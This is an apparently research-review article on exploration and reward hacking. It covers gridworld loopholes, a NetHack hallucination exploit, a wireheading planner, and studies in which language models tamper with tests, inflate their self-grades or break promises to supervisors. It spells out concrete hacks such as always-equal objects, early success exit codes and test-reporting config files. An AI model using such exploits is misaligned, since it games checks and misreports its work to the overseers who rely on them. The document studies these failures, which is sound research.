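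Exploitation is hard to distinguish from confusion when a model doesn't know what earns reward. In the boat race, Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged about −20 points of visible reward, which is too low to suggest that it was exploiting that reward. When the researchers told it to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 that the Thinking version scored without being told. Confusion can also produce a good score. In a test of whether agents interfere with their own off-switch, the Thinking model scored well because it mistook the interruption tile for something to collect.

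The training experiments are more informative. Çağatan and Zhao used a policy gradient method to train four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, the models scored badly on both the visible and the hidden reward. After training, the two largest moved back and forth in the boat race, earning a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0.

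The researchers call this an exploration failure because the models find the loophole immediately and never try a full lap. But trying one would probably not have changed the outcome. An episode lasts 50 steps, each step subtracts 1 point, and each entry into an arrow tile adds 3. A boat that enters an arrow tile on every second step therefore earns 25 × 3 − 50 = 25 points, whether it sails laps or stays in one place. The visible reward gave a model that had found the loophole almost no reason to switch to laps.

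Another environment, called Absent Supervisor, shows more clearly what training rewards. A short path to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. Crossing it costs 30 points of visible reward if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes, and nothing otherwise. The hidden score always includes the penalty. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same environment, gives the totals:

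| Route | Visible reward, supervisor present | Visible reward, supervisor absent | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the tile | 17 | 47 | 17 |
| Around it | 41 | 41 | 41 |

The 14-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. A model that always crossed the tile would average only 32 and 17. To get its averages, the 14-billion-parameter model must have gone around the tile in about two thirds of the supervised episodes and crossed it in nearly all the unsupervised ones. This suggests that it had found the safe route and used it mainly when the supervisor was present, as a reward maximiser would. Çağatan and Zhao, however, write that the model settles on the exploit before it discovers the safe policy. They stopped this run before training had converged. Prompting a model to explore delayed the unsafe behaviour in this environment but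 didn't prevent it. More exploration can't be expected to help when the unsafe route actually earns more visible reward.

### A shortcut that was hard to find

In the gridworlds, an agent can reach the loophole within a few steps. NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels and hundreds of kinds of monster, contained one that took thousands of steps to reach. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) tried to help agents explore the game. They showed a language model, Llama 2, pairs of the game's messages, such as "The door opens", and asked which was the better sign. They then trained a reward function on its answers. This gave the agent an intrinsic reward, meaning one that comes from the training method rather than the task. The reward for a message shrinks each time the message reappears in the same game, which encourages variety much as an exploration bonus does.

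In one task, the agent earns 50 points for standing next to a character called the oracle, who lives at least five levels down. The agents that the researchers compared differed only in their reward:

| Reward used in training | Success at the oracle task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | never |
| Intrinsic reward only | never |
| Both added together | about 30 per cent |

A standard novelty bonus, random network distillation, didn't help with the task either. The researchers watched the successful agent and found that it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mould, killed it, and ate its corpse, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. The agent then stood beside a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the oracle. The program that checks for success only tests whether the oracle's symbol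 is in a neighbouring cell, so it marked the task as complete.

A reader of D'Oro's *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* doubted that this could work so often. The reader argued that because the agent could hallucinate about 385 kinds of monster, it would need to spend some 137 turns next to a monster for a 30 per cent chance of seeing the oracle, and would probably die first. One of the study's lead authors investigated and found another trick. Pressing "Enter" changes the hallucination without letting any game time pass, so the monster never gets a turn to attack.

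The task gives no reward until the last step of the sequence. An agent trained on the task reward alone explored too poorly to reach the 50 points, so training never reinforced exploiting the faulty success check. The intrinsic reward taught the agent to fight and stay alive, which let it reach the loophole. If this explanation is right, weak agents' failure to exploit a reward doesn't show that the reward is sound. Better exploration may expose a flaw even if the reward doesn't change.

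The agent's intrinsic reward, as well as its skill, affected which solution it found first. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the prompt to Llama 2 without much changing its meaning, the new agent went down through the dungeon and found the real oracle, even though the two prompts had led to similar scores in the ordinary game. In a version of the task that didn't count success while the agent was hallucinating, the original method still worked, but less often, which suggests that the loophole was the easier solution.

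The agent did not know about the trick in advance. The language model only compared messages, and the agent apparently found the trick by chance during training. This was one task in one game, and it can't show whether an agent that had read about the trick would have looked for a yellow mould.

### A planner with the shortcut in its model

*AIXIjs* contains a rare experiment in which the agent could predict the effect of the shortcut before using it. The agent is a Bayesian planner that searches a maze for a dispenser, which gives 100 points three times out of four. One tile in the maze lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every later reward is about 10¹⁶, whatever it does. The agent plans six steps ahead. In the published demonstration, it searched for the dispenser until the tile was within six steps, then went straight to the tile.

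Cohen and colleagues predict this behaviour for an agent whose goal is reward, and it required neither random exploration nor an exploration bonus. But the demonstration leaves out difficulties that matter to the question, because the agent had no other goal and no owner who might switch it off. Even if the agent had assigned the tile only a one-in-a-trillion chance of working, the expected gain would have been about 10,000 points per step, far more than the dispenser gives.

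In another *AIXIjs* experiment, the agent started with beliefs of the kind that Leike and Hutter constructed. According to these beliefs, the squares next to it were probably traps where it would lose 5 points per step forever. It lost only 1 point per step by waiting, so it stayed in its corner for the whole simulation, though the maze contained no traps.

How much such an agent explores also depends on what it is uncertain about. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) compares two planners in a maze. The first knows the layout and is unsure only where the dispenser is, while the second is also unsure about the layout and the number of dispensers. The first stays put once it finds a dispenser, but the second may leave to look for a better one.

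An exploration reward can itself have a loophole. *AIXIjs* describes agents that earn reward for observations they consider improbable. When the researchers placed a tile that produced random noise near the start, these agents stopped exploring and watched it indefinitely. An agent rewarded for changes in its beliefs ignored the tile because it learned nothing from the noise.

| Agent | Information about the shortcut beforehand | What the agent did |
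|---|---|---|
| A2C and Rainbow in gridworlds | None | Found the loopholes while exploring and kept using them |
| Language models trained in gridworlds | The grid, but no description of the rewards | Settled on the loopholes during training |
| NetHack agent with both rewards | None | Found the hallucination trick after long training |
| *AIXIjs* planner | A model that included the tile's effect | Went straight to the tile once it was within range |

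Only the planner's behaviour is direct evidence of what an agent does when it knows about a reward shortcut in advance, and the planner had no goal except reward. In the earlier experiments, the Q-learning agents found the corrupt tile by visiting it, and Mentee knew that traps might exist but was not offered a reward shortcut.

### When the agent can't see its reward

All these agents see their reward at every step, and an optimistic agent needs that feedback to correct its estimates. In *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) study agents that don't always see the rewards they earn.

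In their example, an agent stands in a corridor with a small coin close by on the left and a large coin far away on the right. It sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are extremely valuable, so it takes the nearer one without pressing the button. Because it never sees the coin's value, its estimate never falls, and it goes left every time. Posterior sampling can fail similarly, because pressing the button may not be the best action in any world the agent samples. UCB1 neglected the cleaning robot's photographs of the floor for much the same reason.

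The alternative separates exploration from reward. At each step, the agent picks the state-action pair it has tried least often, with a count of N, and calculates

ln t / N.

If the result exceeds a threshold, the agent travels to that pair by the fastest route it has learned. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimated value. With a threshold of 1, it would try every action in every state about 14 times in the first million steps. The agent learns its routes from a signal that records only whether it has arrived, so missing rewards don't affect the routes.

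Parisi and colleagues proved that this method eventually finds the best policy if the agent can always get from any state to any other. They tested it in small environments with five restrictions on seeing rewards and averaged the results of 100 runs. It was the only method that found the best policy in the great majority of runs in every case. Plain optimism worked very well in predictable environments where all the rewards were visible, but it failed when rewards were hidden at random half of the time.

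Some rewards may never become visible, and an optimistic agent would keep trying to see them forever. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a method that alternates between two kinds of episode. In some, the agent is optimistic about its chance of seeing a reward. After n failed attempts, it treats this chance as at most 1 − e^(−β/n), where β is a constant. With β = 3, the limit is 95 per cent after one failure, 26 per cent after ten and 3 per cent after a hundred. In the other episodes, the agent tries to earn reward and assumes the worst about any reward it has never seen. The new method beat the 2024 one on 43 of 48 test problems and did about equally well on the other five.

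Both methods would make the cleaning robot cover its sensor, since they have to find out which rewards are visible. If a covered sensor sent no reading, the 2025 method would eventually make the robot assume the worst and go back to cleaning. But the theory assumes that the agent sees either the true reward or nothing. A covered sensor that reports a spotless floor breaks that assumption, and neither method would detect the error.

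### Rats that want salt for the first time

Rats can change how they value an outcome without first having a good experience of it. They normally find very salty water unpleasant, and laboratory rats get so much salt in their food that they almost never run short of sodium. Researchers can create a shortage with drugs or a special diet. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes how a sound or other cue that rats associate with an intensely salty taste changes from repellent to attractive once they are short of sodium. According to *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, rats in this state also work for salt, even if they have never been short of sodium before and have had no chance to relearn its value.

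Averaging past rewards can't explain this, since the rats' past experiences with salt were all bad. The rats seem to combine what they remember about the cue with what their body needs now. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces this idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that a learned cue's attractiveness depends on the animal's current state, so the same cue attracts a hungry animal more than a full one.

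Brain recordings fit the change in behaviour. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that tasting salt normally lowered the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its resting level. After sodium depletion, salt caused larger peaks in activity than sugar did. The rats were already tasting the salt, so the recordings alone don't show that they valued it before tasting it.

Suppose the cleaning robot had covered its sensor 50 times and never received a reward, because its software rejected dark readings. It then reads that an update has removed this check. UCB1 would keep using the old average, but a planner that accounted for the update could cover the sensor immediately. The rats show that an animal can revise a value just as abruptly.

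The comparison has limits. The rats knew what the cue predicted and had tasted salt before, so the option wasn't untried. They inherited an appetite for sodium, whereas a robot has no inborn need for a high sensor reading. Salt also restored the sodium the rats lacked, so they weren't taking a reward shortcut.

### When people avoid uncertainty

People don't always choose the option they know least about. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* reports an experiment in which 194 people explored four tables, each with two decks of cards. They had to learn which deck on each table contained more cards of a given colour. On every turn, they chose between two of the tables and turned over one card. Exploring earned them nothing, but each correct answer in a later test paid 25 cents.

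The researchers compared three explanations for these choices. People might pick the table where they expected to learn most from the next card, the table they were most uncertain about, or the table where they had seen the fewest cards. Uncertainty predicted the choices best. People tended to choose tables where they had already seen more cards, because they kept returning to tables where the decks were hard to tell apart and they were still uncertain. Simple exploration bonuses, which use the number of cards seen, would predict the opposite.

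On about a fifth of the turns, when people knew very little about either table, the pattern reversed and they preferred the one they knew better. The switch came at a combined uncertainty of 1.28 nats (a unit of information), where total ignorance about two yes-or-no questions is 1.39 nats. That is equivalent to being only about 66 per cent sure of the answer at each table.

Avoiding the more uncertain table gave people less information per card, but they decided faster and did no worse in the test. The researchers think people were saving mental effort. This is a different motive from pessimism, since the cards couldn't hurt anyone. The experiment shows that human curiosity doesn't follow a simple count of past tries. But because the task contained no shortcut, it doesn't show whether someone who knew of a tempting one would test it.

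## Language models: how they explore and when they take shortcuts

Language models first learn by predicting text and imitating example responses. Many then go through reinforcement learning, usually with policy gradient methods, which have no counterpart to optimism. The model writes a response, a program or another model scores it, and training makes similar responses more or less likely depending on the score. A response that the model never writes gets no score, so training can't reinforce it directly, even if its reward would have been high.

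### How a rare behaviour gets reinforced

Suppose the cleaning robot's policy holds a numerical preference for each action and makes the action's probability proportional to the exponential of that preference. On average, a policy gradient changes the preference for action a in proportion to

π(a) × (r(a) − r̄).

Here π(a) is the probability of taking the action, r(a) is the action's average reward, and r̄ is the average reward under the current policy. If the robot covers its sensor once in 1,000 steps and otherwise cleans, the push towards covering is 0.001 × (1 − 0.6004), or about 0.0004. If it covers the sensor once in 10 steps, the push is 0.036, about 90 times as strong.

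UCB1 gives the largest bonus to the actions that the agent has tried least. A policy gradient gives a rare action only a weak push, and an action with a probability of zero gets none. If a language model has a probability p of using a shortcut in each response, the probability that it does so at least once in N independent responses is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Chance per response | At least once in 1,000 responses | At least once in 100,000 responses |
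|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | practically certain |

The formula treats p as fixed, but training changes it. Reinforcing other responses can lower p by making a competing response more likely, or raise it by strengthening a habit that the shortcut also relies on.

Using the shortcut once doesn't mean that it will take over. Much current reinforcement learning of language models uses GRPO, a policy gradient method in which the model responds to the same prompt several times. The weight of each response in the update depends on

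(its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation).

Suppose a model attempts a programming problem 16 times. Fifteen attempts fail equally badly, and one passes by tampering with the tests. The tampering attempt gets a weight of √15, or about 3.9. If seven of the other attempts had solved the problem honestly for the same reward, the tampering attempt and each honest solution would get a weight of 1. If all 16 had passed, every weight would be 0. Training therefore reinforces a shortcut most strongly on problems that the model can't solve.

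Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, followed this process through 325 training runs with two small Qwen3 models. In one set of programming problems, the prompt mentioned a run_tests() function but didn't show it, and a model could earn full reward by writing its own lenient version. In the other, a model could write code that passed only the example tests it had seen. The researchers recorded the first training step at which at least half of the responses exploited the loophole.

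A higher rate of hacking before training did not reliably make this point come earlier. With the same starting model, the timing varied with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem, and even between repeated runs with identical settings. The kind of exploit that was most common at the start didn't always become dominant, either. In the second set of problems, wrong solutions that happened to pass the example tests were fairly common at first, but deliberately writing the expected outputs into the code, which was much rarer, came to dominate.

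Sampling more responses per problem could make hacking start earlier. If each response has a one in 1,000 chance of containing the hack, at least one hack appears in 1.6 per cent of groups of 16 responses and 6.2 per cent of groups of 64. Hacking also tended to start earlier when easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few honest solutions compete with a hack the model has already found. The weights above are consistent with this explanation.

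They used a few of these runs to fit a simulator that predicts when hacking will take over in runs with different settings. Its median error was about 11 per cent. When they used it to choose the order of the problems, hacking took nearly twice as long to take over, on average. At least in these two environments, a designer can therefore considerably delay a model's use of a shortcut without removing the shortcut.

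### What a model's knowledge does to the odds

A model with random weights would almost never write a working exploit for a test program. A pretrained model has been trained on text about test programs, their weaknesses and people who exploited them, which can raise the probability p of writing an exploit from practically zero to one in several thousand. Pretraining can therefore partly serve the purpose that an exploration bonus serves for an agent with no knowledge. Unlike UCB1's bonus, pretraining favours actions that appear in text.

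A model may be able to find an exploit without being inclined to use it. *Investigating reward hacking* describes how EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to produce hacking in Qwen 3 models with reinforcement learning. The group built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit and put hints about the exploits in the problem descriptions. The models still learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

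The group then trained models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each succeeded about 35 per cent of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS succeeded about 25 per cent of the time and Qwen less than 5 per cent. Two models with similar ability can thus have very different values of p, which determines what reinforcement learning can find.

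If developers could measure a tiny p before training, they could use the sampling formula to work out whether a run was likely to find the shortcut. EleutherAI tried to estimate such probabilities in later work. Its researchers gave a model the opening words of reasoning that led towards an exploit, measured how often the model went on to produce one, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to start with those words itself.

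At the first checkpoint, this method put the average exploit rate at about 3 in a billion, while direct sampling put it at about 3 in 10,000. In 100,000 responses, the first rate implies a 0.03 per cent chance of seeing any exploit, and the second about 29 exploits. The method underestimated the rate because it searched for deliberate cheating, while most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code. At one early checkpoint, 35 of 56 exploits followed reasoning without any words such as "cheat" or "bypass". That share fell to about one in six later, when exploits were common.

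The model in that experiment learned from examples of exploits, not from reward, so reinforcement learning may not follow the same course. If it does, a model may first use a shortcut by accident, without a plan or any optimism about an untried action, and only later begin to pursue the shortcut in its reasoning.

### Bandit problems written as text

A language model can also explore within a single conversation, while its weights stay the same. A researcher describes a bandit problem in the prompt, adds each result as it arrives, and asks the model which action to take next.

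*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in this way. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned step by step and was given a summary of each action's results. Step-by-step reasoning wasn't enough with a plain list of past results.

Schmied and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found that a language model can know an exploration rule without following it. They asked a Gemma 2 model to calculate upper confidence bounds before each choice. Its reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time. In those cases, it still chose the action with the best average so far 58 per cent of the time, and the action the rule recommended only 21 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning made it explore more. The model is now several generations old, so the figures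 are mainly of historical interest, but it is still useful to compare what a model works out with what it then does.

In most bandit tests the actions are meaningless labels, such as coloured buttons, so the model's general knowledge doesn't help. Harris and Slivkins (2025) found in *Should You Use Your LLM to Explore or Exploit?* that models were more useful when there were many possible actions with meaningful descriptions, because the models could then suggest good candidates to try. "Cover the sensor" is a meaningful description too, so a model with this skill could recognise the shortcut as a promising candidate. The experiments didn't include a shortcut, so they can't show whether a model would choose it.

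A designer can also use language models as components of an algorithm that explores well. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) built posterior sampling out of three language models. One proposes a plausible hypothesis about the environment, another acts as if that hypothesis were true, and the third revises the agent's written beliefs after seeing the results. On tasks described in language that required careful exploration, this algorithm did considerably better than simpler ways of prompting a model to act.

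As with other forms of posterior sampling, the text the model has processed about a shortcut would affect how often the agent tried it. The algorithm cannot distinguish a hypothesis that favours a shortcut from any other promising hypothesis, so any restraint on taking shortcuts would have to come from the component that chooses actions.

### Exploration bonuses in language-model training

Researchers have also added bonuses to training itself. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) give a model extra reward for final answers it has rarely given to the same mathematics problem, much as UCB1 favours rarely tried actions. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie and colleagues, 2024) adds an optimistic term to training on human preferences, so that the model tries responses other than those it already favours.

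UCB1 gives an untried action an infinite index, but a bonus for rare answers applies only to responses the model has already written. If the model tampers with a test once in 10,000 responses, that response would earn both the reward for passing and the novelty bonus, so the bonus could help a rare hack spread. It could help a rare honest solution in the same way. Both papers evaluate their bonuses by performance on the intended task, so their results don't show which effect would be larger when there is a loophole.

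Çağatan and Zhao ran the closest test, in their text gridworlds. They added an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more possible next words. At a coefficient of 0.01, the models ended up with the same exploits as without the bonus. At 0.1, training broke down and the models wrote incoherent text. More detailed feedback on individual steps didn't prevent the exploits either.

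An entropy bonus makes each choice of word more random, but it doesn't make the model follow an unfamiliar plan for many steps, as R-max or posterior sampling would. The experiment also tests whether exploration can draw a model away from a loophole it finds almost immediately, but not whether a bonus would lead a model to a loophole it would otherwise have missed. The NetHack agent is better evidence on the second question because it found the hallucination trick only when its training included an intrinsic reward, though it wasn't a language model choosing its own actions.

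### Giving a model knowledge of hacks

To study a shortcut that a model knows about but has never used, researchers can describe the shortcut in the model's training documents and then observe its behavior. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, reports an early experiment of this kind. The researchers had a language model write two large sets of documents, one describing a world in which Anthropic's model, Claude, often hacks its reward, and the other a world in which it never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking in similar terms, and neither contained examples of it. Comparing models trained on each set therefore helps separate the effect of what the documents said about Claude from the effect of reading about hacking at all.

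In the largest model, the rate of hacking on leading requests, such as writing a glowing review of a mediocre phone, rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent after training on the first set and fell to 3.5 per cent after training on the second. Explicit reasoning about reward rose from 0.5 to 7.3 per cent after training on the first set and to 2.2 per cent after training on the second. One of the other models didn't hack more after reading that Claude hacks, and the researchers don't know why.

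A more serious hack was much rarer. The researchers showed a smaller model the code that would grade its programs, including comments that pointed out a flaw that let the model overwrite the test function so that every program passed.

| Documents used in training | Attempts to overwrite the test | Chance of an attempt in 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 18% |
| Claude never hacks | 0.01% | 10% |
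| Claude often hacks | 0.09% | 59% |

The last column applies the sampling formula to the measured rates. All three models would almost certainly make at least one attempt in 100,000 responses, so what they had read would affect when they first tried more than whether they tried. Only the model that had read that Claude often hacks ever succeeded, in 0.03 per cent of responses. Failed attempts get no reward, so training has nothing to reinforce.

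When Hu and colleagues followed the documents with more realistic training, attempts to overwrite the tests fell to about zero, but some effects of the documents could remain. In a further experiment, training had made reasoning about reward rare in all the models. The researchers then rewarded the models for hacking in a toy environment, and those trained on documents saying that Claude often hacks became much more likely to reason about reward.

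The model learned from these documents that hacks exist, but also what Claude is like. If it hacks afterwards, it may be imitating the character it read about rather than testing whether a hack works. Turner later gave such imitation as one reason why he expected more reward-seeking than he had in 2022.

### Knowledge first, reinforcement afterwards

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, studied a case closer to that of the robot that has read about its sensor. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they told a model about specific hacks, through documents or instructions, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks where those hacks worked. The model learned to use them and also behaved badly in unrelated tests.

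Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used three hacks:

- return an object that counts as equal to anything, so that every comparison with the right answer succeeds
- end the program with a code that means "success" before any test can fail
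- add a settings file that changes how the testing tool reports its results

They trained two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models on about 70,000 documents describing these hacks. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned one of the three hacks 25 to 30 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 7 per cent for models not trained on the documents.

Before reinforcement learning, models that knew about the hacks used them very rarely when the prompt didn't describe them, and the corresponding models without the documents never did. An optimistic algorithm with the same hacks on its list of actions would have tested each of them early.

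The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on each model twice, again without mentioning the hacks in the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to hack in both runs, and neither GPT-OSS model did. So some models learned to hack during training even though they very rarely did so at first, but knowing about the hacks wasn't enough alone to guarantee that a model would learn to use them.

The results changed when the prompt also described the hacks:

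| Where the model learned of the hacks | Instruction about using them | Models that learned to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | None | Both Olmo models, neither GPT-OSS model |
| Prompt only | Don't use them | All four, at most settings |
| Documents and prompt | Don't use them | All four |

A description in the prompt shows the model the hack at every attempt, whereas the model has to recall a document. That difference seems to have mattered more for the GPT-OSS models than the instruction not to hack did. OpenAI had already trained these models extensively before release, while the Olmo models came almost straight from pretraining. OpenAI's training may also have made the GPT-OSS models less likely to try a hack unprompted.

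Golechha and colleagues also used a different prompt in each of six separate runs of the smaller Olmo model. They told the model not to hack, told it that hacking was misaligned, told it that hacking was fine, asked it to hack, added a neutral sentence, or added nothing. The model learned to hack in every run, and it learned fastest when the prompt encouraged hacking. With only one run per prompt, the exact order of learning speeds means little, but an instruction against hacking didn't prevent it. As with the sceptical robot that uses posterior sampling, a low chance of testing the shortcut at each step gave only temporary protection. Training made the problem worse, because each successful hack raised the chance of the next one.

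As a control, the researchers trained models in the same way but with the hacks disabled. This shows how much of any later misbehaviour comes from learning to hack. Measuring how much the documents contributed to the hacking would take a different control, with working hacks and no documents. The best evidence on that point is the hacking rates before reinforcement learning.

The later misbehaviour bears on Turner's argument that an agent with settled values would refuse a shortcut because taking it might change those values. In one run, the smaller Olmo model gave misaligned responses in 65 per cent of trials in a test where it could frame a colleague. The effect was inconsistent across models and tests, and the control model had also become slightly more misaligned. However, the larger Olmo model had a significantly higher overall misalignment score than its control. Taking a reward shortcut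 can therefore change more than the behaviour that earned the reward, as Turner's agent fears, but these models showed no sign of refusing to hack to prevent such changes.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable largely stopped the misbehaviour from spreading, even though the model still hacked. The evidence from the open models was less clear. On two of the tests, the most misaligned behaviour came from models whose prompts encouraged or excused hacking.

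### When the model writes its own grade

Some shortcuts don't require special knowledge or a lucky discovery. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* trained two models with seven to eight billion parameters to do a task and then grade their own answers from 0 to 1. In one condition, the model's grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but an outside measure of quality determined the reward. In a third, the model didn't grade itself.

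The tasks were simple arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarising news articles in one sentence. The effect was largest for summaries. When their own grade was the reward, models overrated their summaries by about 0.92 on average, close to the maximum possible. Llama 3.1 8B earned a reward of about 0.95 while the real quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when it didn't grade itself.

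Models also overrated their summaries by about 0.55 when the grade had no effect on the reward. They therefore already wrote high grades often, which gave the policy gradient plenty of examples to reinforce. Only the difference between 0.55 and 0.92 can be attributed to the reward. For film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the overrating was only about 0.20 even when the grade was the reward.

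The shortcut didn't always replace the task. The other model, Mistral 7B, still got about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Correct answers didn't increase its reward, but it didn't have to get the sum wrong to give a high grade. Covering a sensor is different, because the robot can't clean while it's at the cupboard.

### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for leading models in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. The models worked as agents in 25 scenarios where they could get a good result without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives these figures:

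| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The range is very wide for models released in the same period that all learned from huge amounts of text, so having read about shortcuts can't alone explain it. Differences in training are a more likely cause. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that models often learn to cheat when training rewards them for passing a check.

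One comparison between related models is consistent with this. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with a function used in grading. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites shortcut-taking rates of 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero, a version of the same model with further reinforcement learning. It describes this comparison as suggestive because only one model family and one set of tasks were covered.

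TechRadar also reports that Gray Swan advises developers to aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. A model that cheats in 0.8 per cent of opportunities has about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities. At 4.1 per cent, the chance is over 98 per cent.

Cheating rates from different tests aren't comparable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. AISI uses another language model to look for this behaviour and treats the results as lower bounds, since the monitor can miss cases. A test that also counted shortcuts that no rule forbids would give higher rates for the same model. *EvalSafetyGap* advises against pooling such figures and recommends that researchers report whether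 the model could see the tests, how they decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

### One act with several possible causes

Language models can cheat for several reasons, and a cheating rate doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose a model controls the cleaning robot and covers the sensor. It may have been exploring and sampled an unusual action by chance. It may have been imitating the many stories it had read in which clever robots cover their sensors. It may have a habit from training tasks in which something similar earned a reward. Or it may have worked out what the grader measures and covered the sensor to satisfy it.

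The rate of 62.8 per cent describes a finished model, after training has reinforced some behaviours and discouraged others, so it isn't a record of first attempts. Unless the model learns from the test, nothing it does there changes its weights, so it isn't exploring the way UCB1 or a policy gradient method does.

Reading the model's reasoning helps only partly. In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, the model tried to solve the problem properly in its written reasoning but then submitted a hack. This happened more often when training penalised the model more heavily for departing from its original behaviour, although that comparison is based on only a few runs.

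A better method is to change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour follows. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, did this with documents. They trained two copies of the same model. One copy read that graders reward a certain way of writing loops in Python and that OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The second copy read the reverse. If F is the first style, the measure is

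grader gap = (rate of F when the grader prefers F and the leadership doesn't) − (rate of F when the leadership prefers F and the grader doesn't).

If the first copy uses F in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows its developer would have a negative gap. If a model uses F more often only because it has read a lot about F, both copies would do so, and the gap would be about zero.

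Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, while gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less. The researchers also tested a version of GPT-OSS 120B that another group had trained to hack its reward. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

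Learning to hack and caring about the grader can go together, but they don't have to. In one example from the research, a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" can cheat constantly without thinking about reward. A model that closely follows what it believes the grader wants may never cheat if it believes the grader rewards honesty.

In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but then turned out to need the tool to finish the work. One copy of the model had been trained on documents saying that graders reward finishing by any means, and the other on documents saying that graders reward admitting failure. The two copies behaved similarly early in reinforcement learning, but by late in training, whether the model kept its promise depended heavily on which documents it had been trained on.
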